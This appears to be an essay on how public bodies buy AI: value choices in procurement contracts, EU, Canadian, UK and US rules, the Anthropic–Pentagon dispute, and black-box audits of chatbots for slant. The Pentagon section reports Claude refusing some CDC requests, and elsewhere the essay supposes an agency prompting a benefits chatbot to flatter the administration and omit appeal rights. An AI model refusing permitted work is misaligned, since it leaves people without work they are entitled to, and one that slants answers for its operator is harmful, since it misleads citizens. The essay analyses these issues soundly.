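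Their main example is COMPAS, the commercial score that Wisconsin courts used to estimate whether an offender would commit another crime. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his score, and Loomis argued that COMPAS unlawfully took his gender into account. He lost in the state's supreme court and asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In 2017 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, agreed that using gender in sentencing raised a serious constitutional question. But he advised the Court not to take this case because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and the Court declined to hear it.

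Wisconsin said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same gender. The vendor's manual lists eight comparison groups, four of men and four of women. Different ways of accounting for gender can push a score in opposite directions. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that used gender as a predictor would lower a woman's score. Comparing her only with other women could make her look more dangerous, because a result that is ordinary among men may be high among women. Under US constitutional law, better prediction alone does not justify treating the sexes differently, so somebody in government should have made this choice and defended it.

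Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin officials had discussed whether to use gender, and they conclude that the state left that decision to the vendor, Northpointe. Their evidence is the court record and public documents, so officials may have discussed the question without writing anything down. But an unrecorded discussion would not have helped Loomis or the judges who had to rule on his claim.

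The state supreme court later tried to fix the problems with the purchase. It let judges keep using COMPAS as long as each report warned them that the tool's method was secret and that it had not been validated locally. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that judges can do much with such warnings, since few have the training to work out how much a missing validation study should lower their trust in a particular score.

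### The case against more process

Public purchasing is already slow, and a comment period for every software order would make it slower. Delay also harms people, including claimants who wait months because an office can't process its files. Extra paperwork may drive away small vendors and leave the large ones with less competition. Agencies also lack the staff to examine a model, and Mulligan and Bamberger concede that agencies that buy a finished product are often being realistic about what they can do.

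They ask for full procedure, however, only where a design choice sets policy. This has some precedent. In 1969 an official advisory body recommended that agencies stop using the exemption for contracts and benefits, and the Department of Agriculture followed that recommendation from 1971 to 2013. The department evidently found the delay bearable for four decades, although taking comments on general rules is easier than taking them on a particular product.

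Expertise is a harder problem. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted central teams to advise many agencies, on the model of the US Digital Service and 18F, two federal technology groups. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and closed 18F. A small city may have no expert to ask. It can still limit the work by making a handful of choices itself and leaving the rest of the engineering to the vendor. A council can debate eight or nine choices in an evening, and most of them require no knowledge of statistics.

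### From the need to the winning bid

Suppose the city wants a new benefits chatbot and a model that selects claims for fraud checks. The statement of need should describe a problem that residents or staff have, such as an eleven-week wait for decisions, and specify how the city will tell whether it has improved. It should also limit the harm the city will accept in return, for example by setting a maximum number of honest claimants investigated each year. A statement that begins "the city needs an AI fraud solution" excludes alternatives such as hiring two more caseworkers. Sales demonstrations can encourage such wording. Johnson and colleagues found that these demonstrations strongly influenced what city staff believed AI could do. In one chatbot purchase, the staff and the vendor never discussed the risk that the chatbot would give people false information.

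Next, the city goes through its inventory of value choices and lists those the vendor may not make, such as where to set the fraud model's threshold and what the chatbot tells people about appeals. The council should adopt the list in open session, and this is the stage to bring in any recommendations from a citizens' jury. Each item needs either the city's decision or the name of an official who will make it by a set date. A requirement like "The system shall be fair" is too vague to count as a decision, because every bidder will say its product is fair.

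The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template that public buyers can attach to their contracts, requires the supplier to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". How much risk claimants should bear is a value choice, and a city that copies the template leaves that choice to the company that gains most from a lenient standard. A city could fix this by replacing "Supplier" with the name of a public official.

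In the solicitation, usually a request for proposals, the city tells bidders what it wants. It should ask them how each reserved choice is set in the product, whether the city can change that setting, and who else can. For the fraud model, bidders should report how many people it wrongly flags and how many it misses at several thresholds, with separate figures for different groups. For the chatbot, they should name the developer of the underlying model and supply the system prompt.

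Many vendors will refuse to disclose details about their AI systems. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that companies cited intellectual property when they declined to answer questions about AI in a solicitation, and that some would not give accuracy figures for different demographic groups. Staff also received figures they couldn't interpret. One privacy specialist could ask for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but didn't know what value would be good enough. The city should therefore set minimum figures, with help from a university or another city if needed, and publish them in the solicitation.

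The way a city scores bids can undo this work. In one of the cities, ten evaluators gave each bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. If disclosure is just another criterion, a low price can make up for secrecy. Suppose price is worth 40 points, technical quality 40 and the reserved choices 20. A cheap bidder that won't reveal its error counts might get 40, 34 and 4, a total of 78. A more expensive bidder that answers every question might get 26, 33 and 18, a total of 77, and lose. The city can prevent this by making the reserved choices a condition of entry and scoring only the bids that meet them. If no bidder qualifies, the city learns that the market doesn't offer what its council decided on, and the council can either relax a condition in public or not buy.

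### The contract and the acceptance test

Vendors generally offer their own standard agreement, which protects them. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls by phone. The Commission's template is a better starting point. It gives the public body the right to audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, to use an independent auditor and to publish the conclusions. The supplier must document what the system is "designed to optimise for" and how accurate it is for particular groups. The public body pays for the auditor, and normally for the supplier's time, unless the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations. A small city should therefore budget for the audit along with the system.

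The template counts a modification as substantial only if it affects compliance with the clauses or changes the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system. This gap matters for chatbots because a vendor could delete a sentence about appeals from the system prompt and argue that the change was not substantial. The contract should therefore separately prohibit anyone from altering a reserved choice without the city's written consent, and require the vendor to keep a dated copy of every prompt and setting. The same rule should cover new features and replacements of the underlying model. If the vendor resells another developer's model, the contract must also require the vendor to notify the city of that developer's changes, because the city has no contract with the developer.

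The contract also needs terms for payment and acceptance. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, quotes the Commission's warning that the model clauses leave both to the rest of the contract. To avoid the incentive created by WISeR, the Medicare pilot that pays companies for refusals, a city should at least ensure that the vendor's fee doesn't depend on how many claims the model flags.

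An acceptance test checks whether the delivered system does what the contract requires, and the city should owe most of the price only if the system passes. Suppose the contract requires replies about a refused claim to give the appeal deadline, and allows at most 1 per cent of them to fail. The city draws 300 questions at random from those residents have asked and keeps them from the vendor. A chatbot with a 1 per cent failure rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of answering all 300 without a failure, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot meets the limit. With 50 questions, the same chatbot would produce a clean result about 60 per cent of the time, so the evidence would be weak.

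The fraud model needs a different test. The city can run it on closed claims that staff have fully investigated and count the honest claimants it would have flagged. The test should include claims that staff picked at random, because using only suspicious ones would distort the results. Checking the results for different ethnic groups may require sensitive data. In the EU, an amendment in force since July 2026 lets organisations that use AI process such data to detect bias where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, but it doesn't require anyone to check for bias.

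Timing is the usual obstacle. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign a contract before they could use the product, and several employees later regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. A short paid trial, with a right to leave if the system fails, avoids most of this problem, though that right is hard to use if the mayor has already announced a launch date.

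The table shows terms that the city might write. The details are examples, and another council could reasonably decide differently on several lines.

| Value choice | Contract term | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model looks for underpayments as well as overpayments | Documentation of what it optimises; count of underpayments found |
| Label | It learns from errors that staff confirmed, not from past suspicions | Data dictionary; sample of training records traced to their files |
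| Training data | The vendor tests it on the city's own closed claims before launch | Signed report with errors for each group |
| Threshold | Only a named city official can change it | Settings log; error counts at several thresholds |
| Missing records | A gap sends the claim to a caseworker and never raises the score | Test claims with records removed |
| Human override | No report ranks staff by how often they agree with the score | List of all reports; override log |
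| Advice on appeals | Every reply about a refusal gives the deadline and a link | Hidden questions, asked again after every change |
| Later changes | No new prompt, model or feature without written consent | Dated copies checked against the consents |
| Vendor's pay | The fee is the same whatever the system finds | Payment schedule and invoices |

Proof that a vendor has complied with a term has to come from something the city can inspect for itself, because the vendor's own certificate is weak evidence.

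### What the rules ask

#### The European Union

The Commission's template is voluntary, and the Commission calls it a working document, not an official position. It goes further than most rules by requiring the supplier to disclose its objective, its main design choices and the trade-offs it made to satisfy the clauses. It doesn't require the supplier to say who had the authority to make them. Several useful terms are optional, including real-time access to logs, help with explaining individual decisions, and publication in a register. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels.

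Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls the clause on accuracy an "empty shell". He expects vendors or standards bodies to fill in the blanks, which would leave the public buyer following rules that others wrote. Few buyers have enough skill to complete the annexes properly, and those that do hardly need the template. The others may think that signing it has dealt with the problem. He would prefer an independent authority with the power to approve AI purchases and certify the standards they rely on.

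A blank is useful because the Commission can't know how many wrongful investigations a town in Portugal would tolerate, and a template that supplied the number would take the decision away from the town. But the document doesn't require an accountable person to fill in the blank. The Commission could keep the flexibility and still require each annex to name the official or council that approved it.

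The EU's AI Act will bind public bodies directly, but later than planned. It treats AI that helps decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. Public bodies that use such a system will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply, and its residents' protection during that time would depend largely on the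 contract.

The EU AI Act's 2030 deadline for public authorities applies only to high-risk systems, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as covering any type of AI system. A chatbot that explains appeals but doesn't assess claims probably falls outside the high-risk category, even though its wording can cost people money. The rights assessment usefully covers who might be harmed and how, but a city could complete it without showing that anyone had authorised the threshold.

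#### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments but not provinces or cities. Before a system goes live, a department must publish the results of an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire about the system's likely effects. Higher scores bring stricter requirements, and the department must update its answers when the system's functions or scope change. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also cover systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid them by having a person make the final decision.

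The directive requires testing for bias and gives people a way to challenge decisions, and the questionnaire includes a question about whom the department consulted. This comes closer to addressing whose values a system follows, but a department can consult widely and still accept the vendor's settings. The deadline is also late for a purchase, because a department that finishes its assessment just before launch, after signing the contract, may discover a bad choice when it has lost most of its power to bargain.

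#### The United Kingdom

British guidance puts more weight on what a purchase is for. The government's 2020 guidelines for buying AI advise public bodies to define the public benefit they want, to describe the problem instead of a preferred product, and to avoid opaque algorithms and dependence on one supplier. The guidelines are not binding, but the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, requires public bodies to have regard to the importance of maximising public benefit. They must also set and publish at least three performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million. A council could include the share of refused claimants who receive correct information about appeals, or it could measure only speed.

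Central government departments must also publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers the tool's purpose, its supplier and the role of staff. It helps outsiders find out what a department bought, usually after the purchase.

#### US states

State rules vary a great deal. Since February 2024, Connecticut has barred its agencies from introducing an AI system until they have assessed whether it would cause unlawful discrimination. California's guidelines of the same year require vendors to disclose generative AI in what they sell and agencies to assess its risks. Neither state asks an agency to show who chose the system's objective. (Federal agencies have separate contract rules on the ideological neutrality of language models.)

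Many local governments borrow documents from the GovAI Coalition, a network that public employees founded to share resources on AI. Its AI FactSheet is a form for vendors to describe a system's training data, test conditions, performance, fairness and explainability. Its template agreement also requires vendors to plan for incidents, fix them and let the government monitor performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important.

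| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main questions | Does it ask whose values the system follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Risk, data, accuracy, security | Partly: the supplier must disclose its objective and trade-offs |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 | Harm to rights, oversight, monitoring | No |
| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | Impact, bias, notice, recourse | Partly, through questions about consultation |
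| UK guidelines and Procurement Act | Advice, plus a general legal duty | Public benefit, value for money, lock-in | Partly: the buyer defines the benefit |
| Connecticut | Binding on state agencies | Discrimination | No |
| California | Binding on state agencies | Disclosure and risks of generative AI | No |
| GovAI templates | Voluntary | Data, performance, fairness, incidents | No |

Any city that wants proof of authority will have to add the requirement itself. It would be enough to add one column to the list of reserved choices, giving the name of the person who approved each choice and the date.

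### How AI reaches city hall

All these documents assume that a public body knows it is buying AI. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often acquire AI in ways that skip competition, negotiation or both. City employees can use a government purchasing card to buy tools priced below a limit that varies by city. They can also use free services such as ChatGPT. Universities, foundations and companies donate systems, as Palantir did when it gave New Orleans predictive policing software. A city can "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without adding its own terms. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, sometimes without letting the city opt out.

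A procurement director explained that her city used price limits to identify the riskiest purchases. That works for vehicles and office furniture, but a free transcription tool can send residents' private details to a company, and a chatbot that costs a few hundred dollars a month can mislead thousands of people about their rights. In one city, the technology department often learned of small purchases only after other departments had made them. Another city required a contract and a central review even for gifts.

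Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside formal competition. They base this on interviews and documents from seven cities, mostly large ones that they reached through personal contacts, not on a count of purchases. Since the interviews ended in June 2024, vendors have built AI into much more everyday software, so these informal routes have probably become more important.

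A checklist attached to the request for proposals would therefore miss many of the systems it was meant to catch. Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review, which staff request by filling in a form or opening a ticket with the technology department. Such a review can cover free tools and gifts, but only if staff request it. One employee was fairly confident of catching new systems because her city had built the review into its online purchasing system. Few of the other cities had anything so centralised.

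A city should decide whether to review a system based on what it will do to people, regardless of its price. The city could forbid staff to use any tool that advises residents, ranks them or helps decide their cases until someone has checked the reserved choices. For a piggyback contract, it would ask the vendor to sign an addendum with the city's terms. Where the vendor allows it, the city would keep new features in existing software turned off until the review was complete. The city usually can't negotiate the terms of free tools, so its only real power is to prohibit their use.

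Checklists also fail when nobody can act on a bad answer. Johnson and colleagues describe a technology director whose city required AI review before purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers asked similar questions and were also refused, but they had no power over the final decision, and many of the purchases went ahead. An outsider can check whether a city's checklist works by asking which products it has stopped.

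## Contract rules on political neutrality in the United States

Most purchasing rules don't address whose values a system follows. The US federal government addresses part of this issue by using contracts to keep developers' politics out of the language models it buys, the fullest attempt of its kind so far. Critics object that this only replaces the developers' influence with the government's, since the officials who judge whether a model is neutral answer to a president with strong views about which models are biased.

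### Two principles and an exception

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". An executive order instructs agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies. His memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), better known as M-26-04, gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order.

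The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output. Neither the order nor the memo defines "dogma". The order gives one example, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the memo leaves out.

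The ban has an exception for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An official who asks for a speech against a carbon tax can therefore have one. The words "readily accessible" seem to also cover slants that the developer discloses, since the order told OMB to let vendors comply by revealing a system prompt, a specification or test results. On that reading, the instructions to Grok that xAI published in July 2025 would be safer than the same instructions kept secret. It is less clear how easily users must be able to find the disclosure. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is public, but it is 79 pages long, and few officials will read it before asking Claude to summarise a report.

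The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Many slants are unplanned or leave no written evidence of a plan, so the ban applies mainly to those that somebody wrote down and then hid. The truth-seeking principle doesn't depend on intent, but a slanted answer can still satisfy it by being true. Grok's two answers on political violence, one about deaths and one about the number of incidents, could both have met it.

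### What vendors must hand over

The memo applies to every request for bids or order for a language model that an agency has issued since December 11, 2025. Agencies should also add the terms to older contracts where practicable, at the latest before they extend them. Every vendor must supply four things:

1. an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
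2. a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials or a developer guide;
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

A large developer already publishes most of this and can provide all of it without revealing the system prompt. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompt and for details of the kinds of output that filters block, any training done abroad, and the vendor's own bias tests and methods. It can also ask what a reseller has added to the model and what the developer changed to comply with another government's rules, which would include those of a US state or the European Union. Vought suggests that models that interact with the public may need this closer review. A city could copy the longer list into its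 own solicitation almost unchanged.

Under the OMB memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where they can. They should make the requirements material to payment, so they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It also exempts models under free open-source licences and AI that contractors use incidentally in their own administration. It expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

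All this information goes to the agency, but the memo does not require anyone to publish it, so a citizen who suspects that a federal chatbot is slanted has no new way to check.

### From "any lawful purpose" to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, began turning the principles into a standard clause. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it circulated a first draft in January 2026, a second in March and a formal proposal in June.

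The March draft went well beyond neutrality. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* points out that the clause overrode conflicting commercial terms, so it would have overridden a vendor's safety policies too. Gibson Dunn (2026) quotes a related term, under which a system "must not refuse" to produce output or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Rules about what a system refuses are value choices, and the draft would have taken many such choices away from vendors. It named no public official to make them, so they would have fallen, within the law, to whoever typed the request.

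In June, GSA withdrew the licence for any lawful purpose and the mention of DEI, but it tightened the duty of neutrality. Vendors previously had to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model followed the principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the new draft required them to ensure it. The draft also listed methods of steering a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and retrieval. This was an improvement because a vendor could no longer argue that a slant in its search tool was not a slant in its model.

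But no vendor can guarantee a neutral model, and a reseller is in an even weaker position. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have to vouch for a developer whose terms it accepted by clicking a box. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) makes the same objection on behalf of contractors who build other companies' models into their products. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the June draft.

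GSA conceded much of this. It issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that agencies can use before formal rulemaking, effective October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

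| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Commercial efforts to ensure the principles | Ensure the principles | Reasonable efforts at accurate, objective answers |
| What it forbids | Favouring "ideological dogma", with DEI as the example | Favouring "ideological dogma" | No ban on embedding partisan judgments |
| Government tests | Methods may stay secret | Disclosed only if used against the vendor | For bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses |
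| Suspension | Until the government is satisfied | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The final clause apparently does not restore the licence for any lawful purpose. Will's detailed account of the clause mentions neither that licence nor the ban on refusals. The clause also requires vendors to tell the government within seven days if they make a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, whereas in March GSA had treated those guardrails as an obstacle. An agency can still negotiate for broader rights in its own contract, so anyone checking a particular purchase would need to look for both terms there.

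The tests are now the most important part of the clause. GSA no longer forbids a vendor to embed an ideology, but it can test for ideological content by its own standard and suspend the model whatever the result. Vendors could at least have argued about what the old ban meant. The June draft would have made the government disclose a test only when it acted on the result, so a vendor might not have learned what the test was until it had failed. Nothing in Will's account suggests that GSA has since promised more disclosure. A vendor that doesn't know what officials count as ideological has good reason to tune its model to whatever it thinks they like.

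The new wording also fits poorly with M-26-04, which still directs agencies to address both principles in their contracts. An agency that relies on GSA's clause alone would have a contract term on truth-seeking but almost nothing on neutrality.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government used national security law, not these rules, to take its harshest action against a developer over the developer's values. The Pentagon and other security agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract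 for AI services.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

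#### The Pentagon's side

The government's main argument is about authority. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

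Some practical evidence supported this worry. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, but for a time a company's safety settings had limited what the agency could do. Later, a dispute arose over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. Such disputes make it hard for commanders to plan operations that depend on the tool.

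#### Anthropic's side

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. AI can combine data that is harmless in separate files into an intimate record, so a limit of "lawful" use may be weak.

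Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another vendor. But besides its engineering argument, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which nearly concedes the Pentagon's point that the values were the company's own.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic just after designating it, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin found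 that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the department used Claude. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The judges gave weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, including through its constitution, and to the occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests.

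The rulings only partly overlap. The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also ruled on the president's order to all agencies and on a ban that stopped defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military work. Doubt about whether a product will meet a buyer's needs is a good reason to buy another one, but a poor reason to stop contractors from using it for unrelated work. The courts do disagree about motive. On the facts in Lin's order, I think retaliation better explains the wider measures, though the Pentagon also had a real commercial disagreement with Anthropic.

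On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it decides, the Pentagon has an appeals court ruling in its favour. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

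#### Private values or a public safeguard

The working test for value capture gives a mixed result here. Anthropic's limits followed the company's opinion, and no public authorised them. But the Pentagon could read the limits, argue about them and leave, so from the department's point of view they do not meet the test's third condition.

The limits came from private values, however, they worked as a public safeguard. Rather than the department, they protected Americans whom the government might watch and people whom a weapon might kill by mistake, and neither group was represented in the negotiations. A term allowing "any lawful use" protects these people only as well as the law and its enforcement do, and the agency running a secret programme usually makes the first judgment about whether it is lawful.

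Restrictions set by the companies themselves were a fragile safeguard. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions under pressure, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A company can remove a protection that it alone created, and a customer can choose another company that never offered it. Congress could settle the matter by legislating limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits would bind the Pentagon and every vendor, and voters could hold lawmakers responsible for them.

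### The case for the rules

The administration has a better case than the title of its order suggests. When officials use one company's model to draft letters, summarise evidence and answer the public, that company's opinions can enter government work without anyone having voted for them. The order cites a 2024 episode in which Google's image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures because Google had tuned it to show diverse people. Google temporarily withdrew the feature. Researchers have also found that many language models lean toward Democrats. The Supreme Court's warning in *Moody* against imposing ideological balance on private speech applies less directly here, because the government is only choosing what to buy. Judge Lin herself stressed that the Pentagon may select whichever vendor it likes.

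The exception for disclosed judgments is the best part of the rules. It doesn't require officials to agree on what neutrality is, and it gives developers a reason to publish instructions that users would otherwise never see.

### The government as captor

The main objection is that the rules replace the developer's values with those of the government in office. Soon after Trump signed the order, EFF argued that it would push developers to undo work that had made their models less biased. The order's wording supports the objection, because it prohibits partisan judgments but names only one side's ideas as dogma. This makes the rule itself partisan, and vendors can tell which answers will cause trouble. The later texts are worded more even-handedly, and GSA has dropped the ban altogether, but the same administration runs the tests.

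Outside comment improved the clause. At a GSA hearing in July, Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, proposed a test for deciding which information about the government's use of AI needs protection. Will notes that the final definition resembles it, though her proposal concerned data rather than neutrality. Companies objected chiefly to promising what they could not control, which was not EFF's main complaint, so a clause can satisfy vendors without protecting the people who use the system. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that earlier commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

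The Anthropic case worried a wider range of groups. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute signed a joint brief supporting the company, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed another with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). Those briefs concern the government's treatment of one vendor, not the neutrality clause. But companies now read the government's test for "unsolicited ideological content" knowing what happened to Anthropic. Developers may also carry changes made for federal buyers into the models they sell to everyone else, because training separate versions costs money.

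An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to set a public system's values. But winning an election gives a president authority over policy, not over which facts a federal chatbot tells citizens about that policy. People who voted for the other side also use the chatbot and help pay for it.

I think a larger weakness is that the rules bind only the vendor, even though the agency has the most to gain from flattering answers about the government. Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a neutral model and adds a system prompt telling it to praise the administration's new work requirements. The ban on developers' judgments doesn't apply, because the developer hasn't encoded any. Vought's memo lists customisable instructions among the controls an agency may ask a vendor about, but it doesn't require the agency to publish the instructions it writes. When an agency builds its own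 model, the memo calls for documentation, but the agency decides whether the requirements apply.

The rules would also not cover most of the slants that cost people money, such as a benefits chatbot failing to mention appeals, because these slants aren't partisan.

### What a neutral version would need

A fairer rule would apply to everyone who can change the system. A public body could start from wording like this:

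> Neither the vendor nor the agency may instruct or train the system to favour one side of a contested political question, or to discourage people from using their legal rights. Each must publish every standing instruction it gives the system, with the date and the name of the person who approved it.

Publishing an AI system's instructions would let the public do most of the checking, as when users found the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt. Some instructions need to stay private, such as those that stop people from extracting personal data. An inspector who does not report to the agency's leadership could check those.

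The rule should not name any ideology. An independent body with reviewers from opposing political groups should choose the test questions and publish the method and results. It can keep some questions secret until after a test so that vendors can't train for them. This would cost more than letting the agency judge. When the reviewers disagree, they should report the disagreement instead of calling one answer biased.

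Vendors need written reasons, time to correct a fault and a right of appeal before the government suspends a model over opinions in its output. The government could keep the power to act immediately against a security fault, as long as it can't relabel a political complaint as a security fault.

Finally, a neutrality clause should not cover limits on how a model may be used. Whether a model favours a party is a separate question from whether it may help with mass surveillance, but GSA's March draft put both into one contract. A legislature should decide whether a model may be used for surveillance. Until it does, a vendor's refusal may be the only limit in place, and an agency that wants to remove that limit should have to explain publicly what it plans to do with the model.

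## Testing a chatbot for its operator's slant

A ban on slant does little unless somebody other than the vendor and the agency can measure it. The White House memo on neutral AI lets agencies ask vendors for their own bias tests, but a vendor decides what its tests cover. A city auditor or a university needs only a list of questions and access to the chatbot to run an independent *black-box test*, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Such a test can show that a chatbot treats its operator's interests more gently than other people's, but it can rarely show that anybody planned this.

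### A procedure for a city auditor

To test the city's benefits chatbot, the auditor starts with a list of, say, 40 topics. The city, the vendor and the developer of the underlying model could each gain from a slant, so the list includes refused claims and appeals, the mayor, a planned cut in housing payments, the tenants' association that criticises the benefits office, and the two companies' lawsuits and rivals. It also includes a few topics in which none of the three has a stake, such as whether dogs should be on leads in parks. If answers on those topics shift too, the cause is probably a general change in the model.

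The auditor should settle the list of topics before seeing any answers. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched for everyday decisions in which AI agents playing people of different races, genders and politics behaved differently. When a scenario showed no difference, they generated another, and they ended up with 506 cases. They point out that such a search can't show how common the bias is. An auditor can also search for bad answers, but should report them separately from the measured results. Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 adults which cases most deserved review, and some participants accepted a disparity because it fitted a stereotype they already held. Residents should therefore be able to add topics but not remove them.

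For each topic, the auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in which side they take. One might ask for a letter arguing that the benefits office refuses too many claims, and the other for a letter arguing that it approves too many. If the operator is a company, the auditor can pair a prompt about a real controversy involving that company with a prompt about one involving a rival.

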